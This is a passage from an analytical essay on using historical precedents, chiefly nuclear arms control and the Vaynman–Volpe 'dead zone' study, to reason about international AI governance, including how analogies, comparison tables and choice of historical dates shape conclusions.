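For inspection, the prior association is that nuclear inspectors can do their job because a bomb needs a scarce, measurable material. An advocate of an IAEA for AI must then argue that specialised chips play the same part. A critic can answer that chips are not radioactive, which makes them harder to detect, and that anyone can copy a finished model without owning the chips that trained it. They are now arguing about evidence, and neither has any reason to mention that both technologies began with scientific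 breakthroughs, or that both belong to the set containing AI, nuclear technology and finance. The method excludes most of the 32 properties that AI and nuclear technology share on Goodman's count, because nobody can connect them to inspection.

Greater overall likeness can even weaken an argument. Scientists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Antarctica resembles Mars today more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, because both are freezing. But cold makes life harder, so the microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Great-power rivalry plays the same role when AI is compared with nuclear technology. A simple table would count it as a match because it affects both, but it made nuclear inspections harder to agree on. The nuclear precedent would therefore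 support the case for AI inspections more strongly if there were no such rivalry over AI.

The same example shows why a match count is not a probability. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher, thought that if two things agreed in nine out of ten known properties, they had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing in another. Nobody has found a defensible way to count the properties, so five matches out of six do not give an IAEA for AI an 83 per cent chance of working. Bartha claims only that a good analogy makes an idea worth investigating.

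A feature's relevance also depends on the conclusion being argued for. Whether AI leaves physical traces is central to the case for inspectors but nearly irrelevant to the case for a scientific panel. One table with fixed rows and weights can't serve both arguments, so whoever makes the table would have to choose the rows again for each proposal.

### The causal connection still needs evidence

Hesse and Bartha explain what an advocate has to show without showing it themselves. The link between measurable material and detection in nuclear inspection is fairly well understood, but the link between, say, private ownership and a licensing agency's success is not.

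An analogy amounts to a proof if the features being compared determine the outcome. Suppose six things determine the price of a used car: its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. Two cars that match on all six must then have the same price, even if colour turns out to be irrelevant. Logicians call such a premise a determination rule. A comparison table would prove its verdict if its dimensions determined which form of governance works. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that establishing such a rule is at least as hard as justifying the original analogy. The table can include irrelevant dimensions, but the proof fails if a relevant one is missing. A car buyer can learn which features matter from thousands of earlier sales, while a policymaker has only six precedents.

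Hesse's causal condition may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. He predicted that lightning would also be drawn to pointed metal rods, though he knew of no causal link between the 12 properties and that one. A strong correlation was enough to make the experiment worth trying. Researchers who study treaties could similarly look for traits that usually go with success, even if they can't yet explain why. But Franklin could test his prediction with a simple experiment, while a government that tests a treaty may have to wait years for the result.

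The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general formula for good analogies exists. According to Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Norton holds that each successful analogy rests on some local fact about the cases, not on its logical form. If so, comparison tables could list places to look for such facts, but nobody could find the facts by adding up the rows.

### Lessons that need little resemblance

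The second sceptical argument is that people who study precedents often want something other than a model to copy. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, examined 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA", and then checked the works' reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions.

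Hatz left out works that made no recommendations or that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case. Those rules suit a review of lessons, but they tend to exclude people who think the analogy offers none. Her sample is therefore good evidence of how writers use the analogy but not of how often it misleads them.

The works fall into four problem areas and draw on different periods of nuclear history. Some cover the early development of a transformative technology, including the scientists who tried to control fission research before the bomb existed. Others cover security and strategy, such as races between rival states. Many discuss international institutions and agreements, with the IAEA as the most familiar model. A newer group covers safety rules within one country, including nuclear liability law, which often makes the plant's operator responsible for an accident,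 limits how much it must pay and requires insurance.

Across these areas, Hatz identifies three uses of the nuclear analogy that do not need close likeness. It supplies concepts, offers cautions, and widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, borrowed the concept of mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a state might not try to dominate others through superintelligent AI if its rivals could sabotage the project. Other researchers combined the logic of nuclear arms races with that of patent races. In their model, spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. Neither argument depends on AI being a nuclear weapon. Differences between two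 fields can even improve a borrowed concept. The Stanford encyclopedia reports that researchers in synthetic biology took "noise" and "feedback" from engineering and refined them partly by noticing where cells and circuits differ.

The main caution comes from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, which the Soviet Union rejected. Boudreaux and colleagues, one of the groups in the review, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and they warn against AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the start of the Cold War, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. If the terms were the obstacle, fairer ones might make an AI agreement acceptable, but not if the obstacle was general hostility. Drawing a warning from a precedent therefore requires a causal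 argument, as drawing a recommendation does.

The same failed plan also serves the third use. Serious politicians once considered giving up national control of the most powerful technology of their time, which makes it harder to dismiss similar ideas for AI as absurd. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the idea of international control on this basis, while acknowledging that states would have to give up much of their sovereignty and that there is no modern precedent. This use needs almost no likeness, but it shows only that a proposal deserves discussion, not that it is a good one.

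Hatz concedes that all three uses benefit from "some minimal commonality" between the cases. How much they need depends on what someone goes on to claim:

| Use | Example | What must be true of AI for the lesson to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Deterrence by threat of sabotage | Rivals can find each other's projects and disable them |
| Cautions | Failure of the Baruch Plan | Rivals would reject a deal that preserves another state's lead |
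| Wider policy imagination | International control of a technology | Very little, since the claim is only that the idea deserves a hearing |

Hatz's review undermines the ranking but not the tables themselves, because the right-hand column contains the sort of facts that a comparison table records. The proposal for mutual sabotage depends on whether rivals can see and reach AI projects, and a high total for nuclear technology would not compensate for a "no" on that row. Some cautions even come from the rows where AI and the precedent differ. Many of the works in the review conclude that a copy of the IAEA would not suit AI because software is harder to track than uranium, and a table that lists such differences is useful even if nuclear technology ranks last.

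A mismatch can also strengthen a lesson. Toby Ord, another of the writers Hatz reviews, studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He argues that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build very powerful systems, because their ideas would leak and close rivals would leave them little time for it. The Soviet spies brought home designs, but engineers still had to produce the plutonium, whereas a thief who copies an AI model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it.

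## Whether technology traits predict which agreements succeed

Most comparison tables rest on plausible assumptions, such as that inspectors do better with uranium than with software. Few people who make these tables have checked whether the traits they rate correlate with agreements that governments actually reached. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rated 24 weapons technologies on two traits and compared the ratings with the history of arms control.

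They first replaced the usual yes-or-no row for dual use with two traits. Nearly every weapon has a civilian counterpart, so a "yes" in that row puts tanks and uranium plants in the same group. The first trait, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

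Each trait creates a different problem for an arms control agreement. Low distinguishability means states need more inspection to catch cheating. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, so a rival can check on it from a distance, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. High integration makes each inspection riskier for the inspected state, because inspectors also see things unrelated to the agreement. Inspectors looking for armed drones at a drone factory might also learn the weak points of other military drones, which buildings to bomb in a war, and how a company makes its best commercial power systems.

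States can usually accept close inspection of a technology that has few other uses, or do without it where they can see violations from outside. When a technology has many other uses and violations can't be seen from outside, states need inspections that are too risky to allow. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

### Scores and outcomes for 24 technologies

The codebook breaks distinguishability into four attributes: the technology's physical properties, how it is developed, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version could be converted to military use. Integration has two attributes, the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit. Coders score integration separately for the military and the civilian economy. Each overall score is high or low, and where the attributes conflict, the coder decides which matters most. For example, Pakistan developed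 its Babur cruise missile largely in secret alongside ordinary aircraft production, which suggests low distinguishability. Vaynman and Volpe still scored cruise missiles high because anyone can recognise them once an army deploys them.

To find their cases, they used existing lists of military technologies, the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010, and histories of failed negotiations. Five technologies changed enough to need two entries each, including rockets, which became easier to distinguish around 1970. That makes 29 episodes. The next table counts an episode as an agreement if it produced any formal limit, however weak:

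| Type of technology | Episodes | Agreement | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Rockets after 1970; early space technology | 2 | 0 |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16, mostly conventional weapons such as aircraft, warships and artillery | 16 | 0 |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Nuclear; chemical; biotechnology before 1953; rockets before 1970; early rifles; hypersonic vehicles | 3 | 3 |
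| Hard to distinguish, many uses (the "dead zone") | Cyber weapons; drones after 2006; motor vehicles; biotechnology after 1953; space technology after 1970 | 1 | 4 |

Three of the 16 agreements in the second row (on airships, railway guns and torpedoes) consisted only of controls that the winners of a war imposed on the losers. Vaynman and Volpe treat these three as neutral evidence.

They also predicted what kind of monitoring each agreement would have, and the record broadly fits. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without any inspectors, since intelligence services could watch the shipyards. A 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed inspections of tanks and combat aircraft but restricted when and where inspectors could carry them out. The nuclear and chemical agreements, which cover weapons that armed forces keep apart from their other equipment, had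 the strictest inspections of civilian industry.

### Nuclear technology and biotechnology

The contrast between nuclear technology and biotechnology illustrates the theory most clearly. In both, military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. In 1967 an American official argued that outsiders could often locate a nuclear facility but could rarely tell what went on inside without inspecting it. States accepted inspectors partly because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspections to steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they mentioned no wider danger to security. They also thought inspectors could show the Soviets that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give them less reason to attack.

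Biotechnology has many more uses. American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982 and had approved more than 125 by 2000. Weapons inspectors would have needed access to company laboratories that held trade secrets, and to defensive research that an enemy could exploit. The biotechnology industry fought inspections, and negotiations to add them to the Biological Weapons Convention failed in 2002.

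The dates weaken this explanation for the original treaty. Governments agreed to it in 1972, and by Vaynman and Volpe's account, commercial uses multiplied only after a new method of genetic engineering appeared in 1973. However, they date high integration from 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. They report that the treaty's drafters already saw biotechnology's spread as an obstacle to inspection, but they also give reasons that have little to do with technology. The Soviet Union would not accept intrusive inspections. The United States had decided to give up its own biological weapons, saw little military value in them, and assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat.

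### How much of the pattern each trait explains

Distinguishability accounts for nearly all of the pattern in the table. All 18 easily distinguished episodes had an agreement, compared with four of the other 11. If the seven failures were distributed at random among the 29 episodes, all seven would be in the hard-to-distinguish group about once in 4,700 tries.

That figure overstates the strength of the evidence because it was calculated as if the episodes were independent. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces is counted separately for aeroplanes, for helicopters, and for armoured vehicles and artillery. The entry for machine guns mostly refers readers to the agreements on rifles. The 16 successes in the largest group therefore come from fewer than 16 separate agreements.

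The evidence for integration is much weaker. Among technologies that are hard to distinguish, three of the six with few uses had an agreement, against one of the five with many uses. If the four agreements had fallen at random among the 11 episodes, a gap at least that large in the theory's favour would appear about 35 per cent of the time. Governments never tried to limit early rifles, hypersonic vehicles or motor vehicles, so these arguably should be left out. That would leave three of four against one of four, which looks better for the theory but rests on only eight episodes.

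The answer also depends on how chemical weapons are classified. Chemical technology and later biotechnology have identical scores, since both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless place chemical technology among those with few uses and biotechnology in the dead zone. They justify this by asking whether military or commercial concerns mattered more in each negotiation. The chemical industry was used to government inspectors and had fewer secrets left to protect, so it eventually accepted the treaty's inspections. This explanation may well be right, but it comes close to using the outcome to decide which prediction to test.

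Airships have the same mix of few military and many civilian uses, and Vaynman and Volpe count them as widely used. If chemical technology were classified the same way, two of the five technologies with few uses would have agreements, compared with two of the six in the dead zone, which is hardly a difference. If only military use counted, biotechnology would leave the dead zone instead, and the figures would be four of seven and none of four. The apparent effect of integration can therefore be almost absent or quite strong, depending on a rule the codebook doesn't specify.

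The theory is also hard to contradict. For technologies that are hard to distinguish but have few uses, it predicts "modest" prospects. Vaynman and Volpe count both the nuclear treaty and the failure of a proposed missile freeze in 1964 as strong support for that prediction. They treat the absence of any agreement as strong support in the case of motor vehicles but as neutral in the case of early rifles. They don't class any episode as evidence against the theory.

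The missile freeze arguably should count, at least in part, against the idea that technology traits predict which agreements succeed. Long-range rockets had few uses at the time, so inspections should have carried little risk of exposing other secrets. Yet while American negotiators publicly proposed inspections, American officials privately concluded that inspecting production facilities might reveal sensitive details of US warheads and would not be in the country's interest.

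Government documents offer better evidence for integration than the count does. By the 1980s, armed forces and businesses used satellites in many ways, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a full ban on anti-satellite weapons, because systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. It added that inspections could disclose too much about American space systems. These two reasons match the two halves of Vaynman and Volpe's mechanism. But a government that simply did not want a ban would also have had cause to give them.

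### Whether AI belongs in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI falls in the dead zone. Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. So many other technologies will also use AI that inspecting one system could expose several others. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what they possess, although a state could then respond only after the damage was done.

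Efforts of this kind on cyber weapons, which are also in the dead zone, have had limited results. The United States and China agreed in 2015 to reduce industrial espionage. UN members endorsed norms on state-sponsored cyberattacks in 2021, but the norms are not binding and nobody verifies compliance.

The verdict on AI is an extrapolation, because AI is not among the 24 technologies in the study. The study's rules would probably exclude it, since they cover only weapons and the platforms that carry them, not components or technologies such as electricity that make other equipment work better. The appendix gives quick ratings to a dozen of these excluded technologies. It rates semiconductors and high-performance computers, the two closest to AI, as hard to distinguish and widely used.

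Vaynman and Volpe had a good reason for the exclusion. They judged that governments had little to gain from limiting such technologies, so including many of them without agreements would have made the theory look stronger than it is. But the exclusion leaves the study with no tested case that closely resembles AI. Their statement that no international agreement limits the excluded technologies is also doubtful. For early drones, they count export controls as an agreement, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose control lists also cover electronics and computers.

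Another problem is that the ratings cover different stages of the two technologies. The nuclear ratings are based mainly on the capacity to produce bomb material, which is what inspectors monitor, while the AI ratings are based on finished military systems. The closer AI equivalent of a uranium plant is a computing cluster, the large group of linked chips on which a company trains a model.

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies the theory to clusters of thousands of advanced chips. He places them somewhere between ballistic missiles and biotechnology. A cluster is a large physical installation, like a missile silo, and it needs so much power and cooling that outsiders have a good chance of finding it. But it may also serve legitimate businesses and weapons programmes in the same building, as a biotechnology plant may.

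Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation. Because the rule would cover both military and civilian runs, inspectors would not have to tell them apart. They would only have to find out whether a large run was under way and whether anyone had declared it. Clusters might then belong with aircraft and warships, which are easy to distinguish but widely used, and every episode in that group had some kind of agreement.

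AI is only partly comparable to warships, because a satellite can spot a data centre but can't measure how much computation went into one model. Inspectors might ask how many chips a site holds, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers could also reveal how quickly the inspected country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do secret work.

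Daley warns that better technology may not solve this, because better monitoring can also make spying easier. A series of brief reports confirming that a laboratory had stayed within the limit might show how often it runs experiments. Someone who combined those reports with satellite images, power use and job advertisements could work out its development schedule. Since a rival could store the data and analyse it years later with stronger AI, a cautious government would have to guard against methods that do not exist yet. It would release less information, and its rival would become more suspicious and demand more access. An improvement in monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach, but a comparison table with a single row for verifiability would count it only as a benefit.

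Daley's proposed remedy is "filterability". Monitoring systems would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country could check what they had collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have shown how to reduce leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but not across a whole agreement against a hostile government. Daley has therefore described a way clusters might escape the dead zone, but it is still unproven.

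He also gives an example of how politics can affect a rating that seems purely technical. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and the number of inspections needed to settle the remaining doubt depended on how much risk each government would accept. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. A rating of "high" or "low" for distinguishability involves a similar judgement about how much doubt is tolerable, so two governments with the same evidence may disagree about it.

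Overall, the dead zone seems a reasonable place for finished military software and too pessimistic a place for very large training runs.

### Why six precedents cannot test six dimensions

Despite its faults, Vaynman and Volpe's study has 29 episodes to test four combinations of traits. The usual table comparing AI with precedents has far more combinations than cases. Six yes-or-no dimensions allow 64 combinations, and six precedents can cover at most six of them. At least 58 combinations, quite possibly including AI's, have no precedent in the table.

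Suppose a rule states, for each of the 64 possible profiles, whether governance will succeed. If the precedents have six different profiles, 2^58 rules (about 288 quadrillion) match their outcomes. If AI has a seventh profile, half of those rules predict success for AI and half predict failure, so the precedents alone give no reason to prefer either prediction.

Most of those rules are very complicated, and an analyst would sensibly prefer a simple one, such as "governance succeeds if there is a chokepoint and the harm is easy to see", but simple rules can also fit by chance. There are 164 rules that use no more than two of the six dimensions. If coin tosses had decided whether each precedent succeeded, each rule would have a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six results, so on average between two and three of the 164 would fit perfectly. An analyst who tries simple rules until one fits can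 therefore expect to find one even if the dimensions have no effect on success.

### What would count as a test

A proper test needs more cases, including failures. Vaynman and Volpe looked for failed negotiations, unlike the researchers who built the environmental datasets. But they count technologies instead of negotiations, so three failed rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons appear as one episode, while the 1990 treaty on conventional forces appears in four. Counting each serious attempt at an agreement once would correct both distortions and remove cases like motor vehicles, where nobody attempted one.

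Someone who did not develop the theory should assign the scores, ideally without knowing the outcomes. Engineers could rate descriptions of each technology that don't mention treaties. At least two people should rate every case so that the researchers can report how often the raters agree. The codebook for the 24 technologies does not require a second rater.

Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who guess will sometimes give the same answer. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

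κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders each rate 18 of the 29 episodes as easy to distinguish, and their ratings match on 25 of the 29, or 86 per cent. Given how often each uses the "easy" rating, they would agree on about 53 per cent by chance. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is therefore (0.86 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53), or about 0.7. That would be respectable, but the four disputed episodes could still matter a great deal in a group of only five or six.

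A rule should also predict cases that nobody used to build it. One simple test is to remove an episode and predict that it turned out the same way as most of the remaining episodes of its type. A rule's score is the number of correct predictions after repeating this for all 29 episodes. A rule based on distinguishability alone gets 25 right, compared with 22 for predicting an agreement every time.

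Adding integration, which makes four types instead of two, brings the score back down to 22. The fall comes entirely from the six technologies that are hard to distinguish but have few uses. They split three to three, so removing any one of them leaves a majority with the opposite outcome, and the prediction is wrong. Tossing a coin for those six would get about three right and bring the total back to about 25, no better than using distinguishability alone. This test leaves out the theory's predictions about the kind of monitoring, where integration may matter more. But it gives little reason to use a table's integration row to predict whether governments will reach an agreement at all.

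Qualitative comparative analysis, which the sociologist Charles Ragin developed in the 1980s, suits samples too small for ordinary statistics. The analyst lists every combination of traits, notes which ones always go with success, and removes any trait that makes no difference. In this dataset, easily distinguished technologies had agreements whether they had few uses or many, so the number of uses (integration) can be removed. Being easy to distinguish was enough for some kind of agreement, and this covers 18 of the 22 agreements. The other four, on nuclear, chemical and (twice) biological weapons, need another explanation. They include the agreements people most often cite as precedents for AI.

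The method can find combinations of causes, but small changes in coding can change its results. A pickup truck with a machine gun on the back counts as hard to distinguish because its crew can hide or remove the gun. If a coder judged the gun obvious, the truck would become an easily distinguished technology without an agreement, and the result would no longer hold. With six dimensions and six precedents, at least 58 combinations have no precedent. The analyst would also have to decide what to assume about these, and different assumptions can produce different rules.

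Forecasts avoid some of these difficulties because nobody can adjust a score to suit an outcome that has not happened. Vaynman and Volpe offer one for hypersonic weapons, which they rated hard to distinguish from spacecraft because countries were still mostly testing them. They expect the weapons to become easier to distinguish and more widely used if the United States, Russia and China deploy them in large numbers on military launchers. Agreements should then become possible, provided the governments can limit what inspectors see.

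## Which year of a precedent's history to compare

If hypersonic weapons become easier to distinguish from spacecraft, they will repeat a change that long-range rockets went through around 1970. A table that gives "rockets" or "nuclear technology" a single score hides such changes. A score that is accurate for one year may be wrong a decade later, and the lesson for AI may depend on the year chosen.

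### Rockets and satellites

In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites could already find Soviet launch sites, and by 1962 intelligence analysts believed they had identified the main facilities of the Soviet space programme. But they struggled to distinguish that programme from the military one, because both used the same boosters and launch facilities. The United States therefore asked to inspect space-launch sites as well as missile sites. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

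By the early 1970s, space rockets and military missiles had diverged. Space rockets had grown larger to lift heavier payloads, still burned liquid fuel, and took off from well-known sites with extensive support buildings. Armed forces had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence could easily tell the two apart. In the 1970s SALT talks on limiting long-range missiles, the United States stopped demanding inspections and agreed on limits with the Soviet Union.

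Other things had changed too. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave both governments a reason to manage nuclear risks, but it came before the failed talks, so it can't explain why later ones succeeded. Better satellites are a more plausible explanation, although the 1971 estimate emphasised visible differences between the rockets. The Soviet Union had also caught up in strategic weapons, which probably made equal limits easier to accept.

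Space technology moved in the opposite direction. Early satellites had few uses, and American analysts could usually work out what the Soviet ones were for. A 1966 report concluded that the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide bombs in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such weapons without providing for inspections. In the 1970s the superpowers began building space stations and the Space Shuttle, which could manoeuvre close to other spacecraft. During talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to prove that it was harmless.

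In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the second SALT agreement, on strategic nuclear weapons, while making little progress on anti-satellite weapons. Poor relations between the two governments can't fully explain the difference, though the governments may have valued the two kinds of weapon differently.

### Nuclear technology at four dates

Nuclear technology changed at least as much. The table below gives ratings for 1939, just after the discovery of fission; 1946, when only the United States had the bomb; 1957, when governments founded the IAEA; and 1968, when they agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The ratings are rough judgements.

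| Year | State control | Diffusion | Verifiability | Agreement about the danger | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Low: mostly university scientists | Knowledge widespread, no weapons | Low: little to inspect | Low: a few worried physicists | Researchers can warn governments early but can't rely on secrecy |
| 1946 | Very high | One state with weapons | Low: no inspectors, and a closed Soviet Union | Wide among the American public, weaker among leaders | Radical plans get a hearing, but rivals won't disarm or open up first |
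| 1957 | High, with a growing role for industry | Three states with weapons, reactors spreading | Limited: inspections of particular sites | Fairly high about bombs, lower about reactors | Begin with partial inspections in return for a benefit |
| 1968 | High | Five states with weapons | Medium: wider inspections promised | High between the superpowers about further spread | Leading rivals can agree to stop others from catching up |

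The 1946 row needs the most explanation because people who cite it often mean different plans. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe how experts including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for the American government in March 1946. The experts thought inspections alone would not be enough. They wanted a UN authority to own all uranium mines and dangerous facilities, and to spread the facilities among countries so that no state would gain a great advantage if the system collapsed.

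Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the UN's atomic energy commission, presented a tougher version in June. His plan removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and called for swift punishment of violators. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up little until later. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its science and of its uranium supplies, and that it would have to give up both at once under the plan.

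The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko replied days later with a plan to destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect. It kept the veto and left each country to punish its own violators. Each side asked the other to take the first risk. In December, ten commission members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors, while many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, though they lost it in August 1949. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would probably have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. But Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the episode is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They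 recommend studying how officials made decisions and relying less on the fact that the plan failed.

The IAEA of 1957 was far more modest. Before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its inspectors covered only the facilities and materials named in particular agreements, usually because an exporter had made inspection a condition of sale, according to the history excerpted by BlueDot Impact. Signore Galilei's blog post about superintelligent AI, *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), compares this agency with the Baruch Plan and suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. That is reasonable, but a partial system can also help the technology spread. Vermeer notes that Atoms for Peace, the American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of weapons even though it produced much of today's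 system for containing them.

By the 1960s the superpowers had a new reason to cooperate. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, expected that eight more states would be able to acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, and many others later as costs fell, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Four of the eight (China, India, Israel and South Africa) eventually built them, though South Africa later dismantled its own. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports Boudreaux's argument that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit further spread. If that is right, the treaty is a poor guide for a country that still hopes to win the AI race outright.

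Even 1968 may be too early to cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a success. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, a repost of the Asterisk essay, points out that the treaty at first lacked effective verification and that France, China and several states with active weapons programmes stayed out. People who draw comparisons with the treaty often credit the 1968 agreement with the membership and inspections of later decades.

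Careful writers can also mix dates. Zaidi and Dafoe study the years from 1943 to 1951, but they think nuclear activity is easier to verify than AI partly because outsiders can detect the deployment of intercontinental missiles. No country had deployed any by 1951. In those years, verification was one of the main obstacles to an agreement, and the Soviet test of 1949 surprised most American intelligence officials.

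Some papers deliberately use more than one date. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* draws one lesson from the Baruch Plan, that countries resist giving up sovereignty, and another from the SALT agreements, that bitter rivals can still cooperate. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) follows the order of nuclear history, with an international agency first and then a non-proliferation agreement to back it up. Under this proposal, only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. Treating the precedent as a sequence avoids having to pick the one year that AI most resembles, but it assumes that AI will allow time for each step, and the nuclear steps were 11 years apart.

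### Whether control gets harder with time

A table's maker could adjust an old score without rating every date if technologies always became harder to control as they matured. David Collingridge described such a pattern in 1980. Early in a technology's life, governments can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, control is slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that writers who cite this dilemma often neglect his remedies. Collingridge wanted governments to keep several technical options open and to favour decisions they could later reverse, which would usually mean many small installations instead of a few huge ones.

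The internet fits the pattern well. In 1974, when researchers published its basic protocols, the American government was paying for much of the work and few people saw any danger to human safety. In 1995 the government privatised the main network. Security problems became serious later, when the internet was connected to critical infrastructure. Vermeer suggests that a different early design for the system that translates website names into addresses might have made censorship harder. Comparing AI with the internet of 1974 suggests that governments can fund research and leave the design to engineers, and using 1995 instead suggests that they can hand a working system to private companies. A comparison with today's internet would have to include the cost of fixing problems that nobody planned for.

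Vermeer's table barely shows these changes. Only one cell mentions time, describing the internet's barriers to competition as "decreasing over time". In a footnote, Vermeer dates the genetic engineering column to 1975 and warns that threats and the technology have changed since. The other three columns have no date, so a reader can't tell which year of nuclear technology the table compares with genetic engineering in 1975.

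The history of genetic engineering supports a voluntary pause in AI research much better if the comparison uses 1975 rather than 2019. About 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, attended the 1975 Asilomar conference, and researchers everywhere had observed the pause that preceded it. By 2013 scientists had a more precise editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, and the later debate over editing human embryos raised harder ethical questions. When some scientists called for a worldwide moratorium in 2019, after the birth of the first gene-edited babies, other leading scientists called it unnecessary and unhelpful.

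Nuclear technology fits Collingridge's pattern only in part. The world saw what the bomb could do within weeks of the first test, so ignorance of the harm was not the main obstacle in 1946. Disarmament became harder as the number of weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Yet governments found it easier to agree on limiting the spread of weapons in 1968 than on international control in 1946, and missile limits also became easier as rockets matured. A table's maker therefore has to check what changed between two dates, rather than adjust a score only for the time that passed.

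### Four rules for matching dates

An analyst who wants to compare AI in late 2026 with a precedent "at the same stage" needs a rule for deciding what counts as the same stage. Four plausible rules pick different years of nuclear history:

| Rule | AI in late 2026 | Matching nuclear year |
|---|---|---|
| Years since the first demonstration | Four years since the release of ChatGPT | 1949, four years after the first bomb test |
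| Share of users reached | A few leading developers, a very large public | 1964 or later, counting developers; no match for the public |
| First major accident | None with the public impact of Hiroshima | Before August 1945 |
| Strength of existing institutions | A UN scientific panel but no inspectors | 1946 |

The first rule is the easiest to apply and has the weakest justification. It assumes that both technologies develop at the same speed, and its result depends on which year counts as the start. Counting from the 1950s, when AI became a serious field of research, gives about 70 years and moves the matching nuclear date to around 2015. Even if 1949 is the right match, it suggests only that a country shouldn't plan on keeping a monopoly. The same four years would put the internet at 1978, when it was still a research project.

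Choosing the comparison year by number of users works better for the internet than for nuclear technology. If a billion people use AI, that is about one person in eight, a share the internet reached in the early 2000s. Nuclear weapons have no comparable users, so the nearest equivalent is the number of actors that can build them. Belfield thinks rules for the most advanced AI could concentrate on five to ten companies. Five states had tested nuclear weapons by October 1964, and nine have them today, so matching by the number of builders allows any year in roughly the past six decades. That comparison would direct a policymaker towards non-proliferation, while matching by users would suggest that AI is a consumer technology that is already hard to withdraw.

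The accident rule suits arguments that depend on public alarm. Hiroshima was a deliberate attack, but it made the danger obvious to people who knew no physics, which is the effect the rule is meant to capture. If Hiroshima counts, AI is still in the period when the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt, in 1944, to start planning for international control before anyone had used the bomb. If only accidents count, the matching point in nuclear history could be decades later, since Chernobyl happened in 1986. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a new technology may not produce such a vivid example before governments try to regulate it, in which case the rule would leave AI at the early stage indefinitely.

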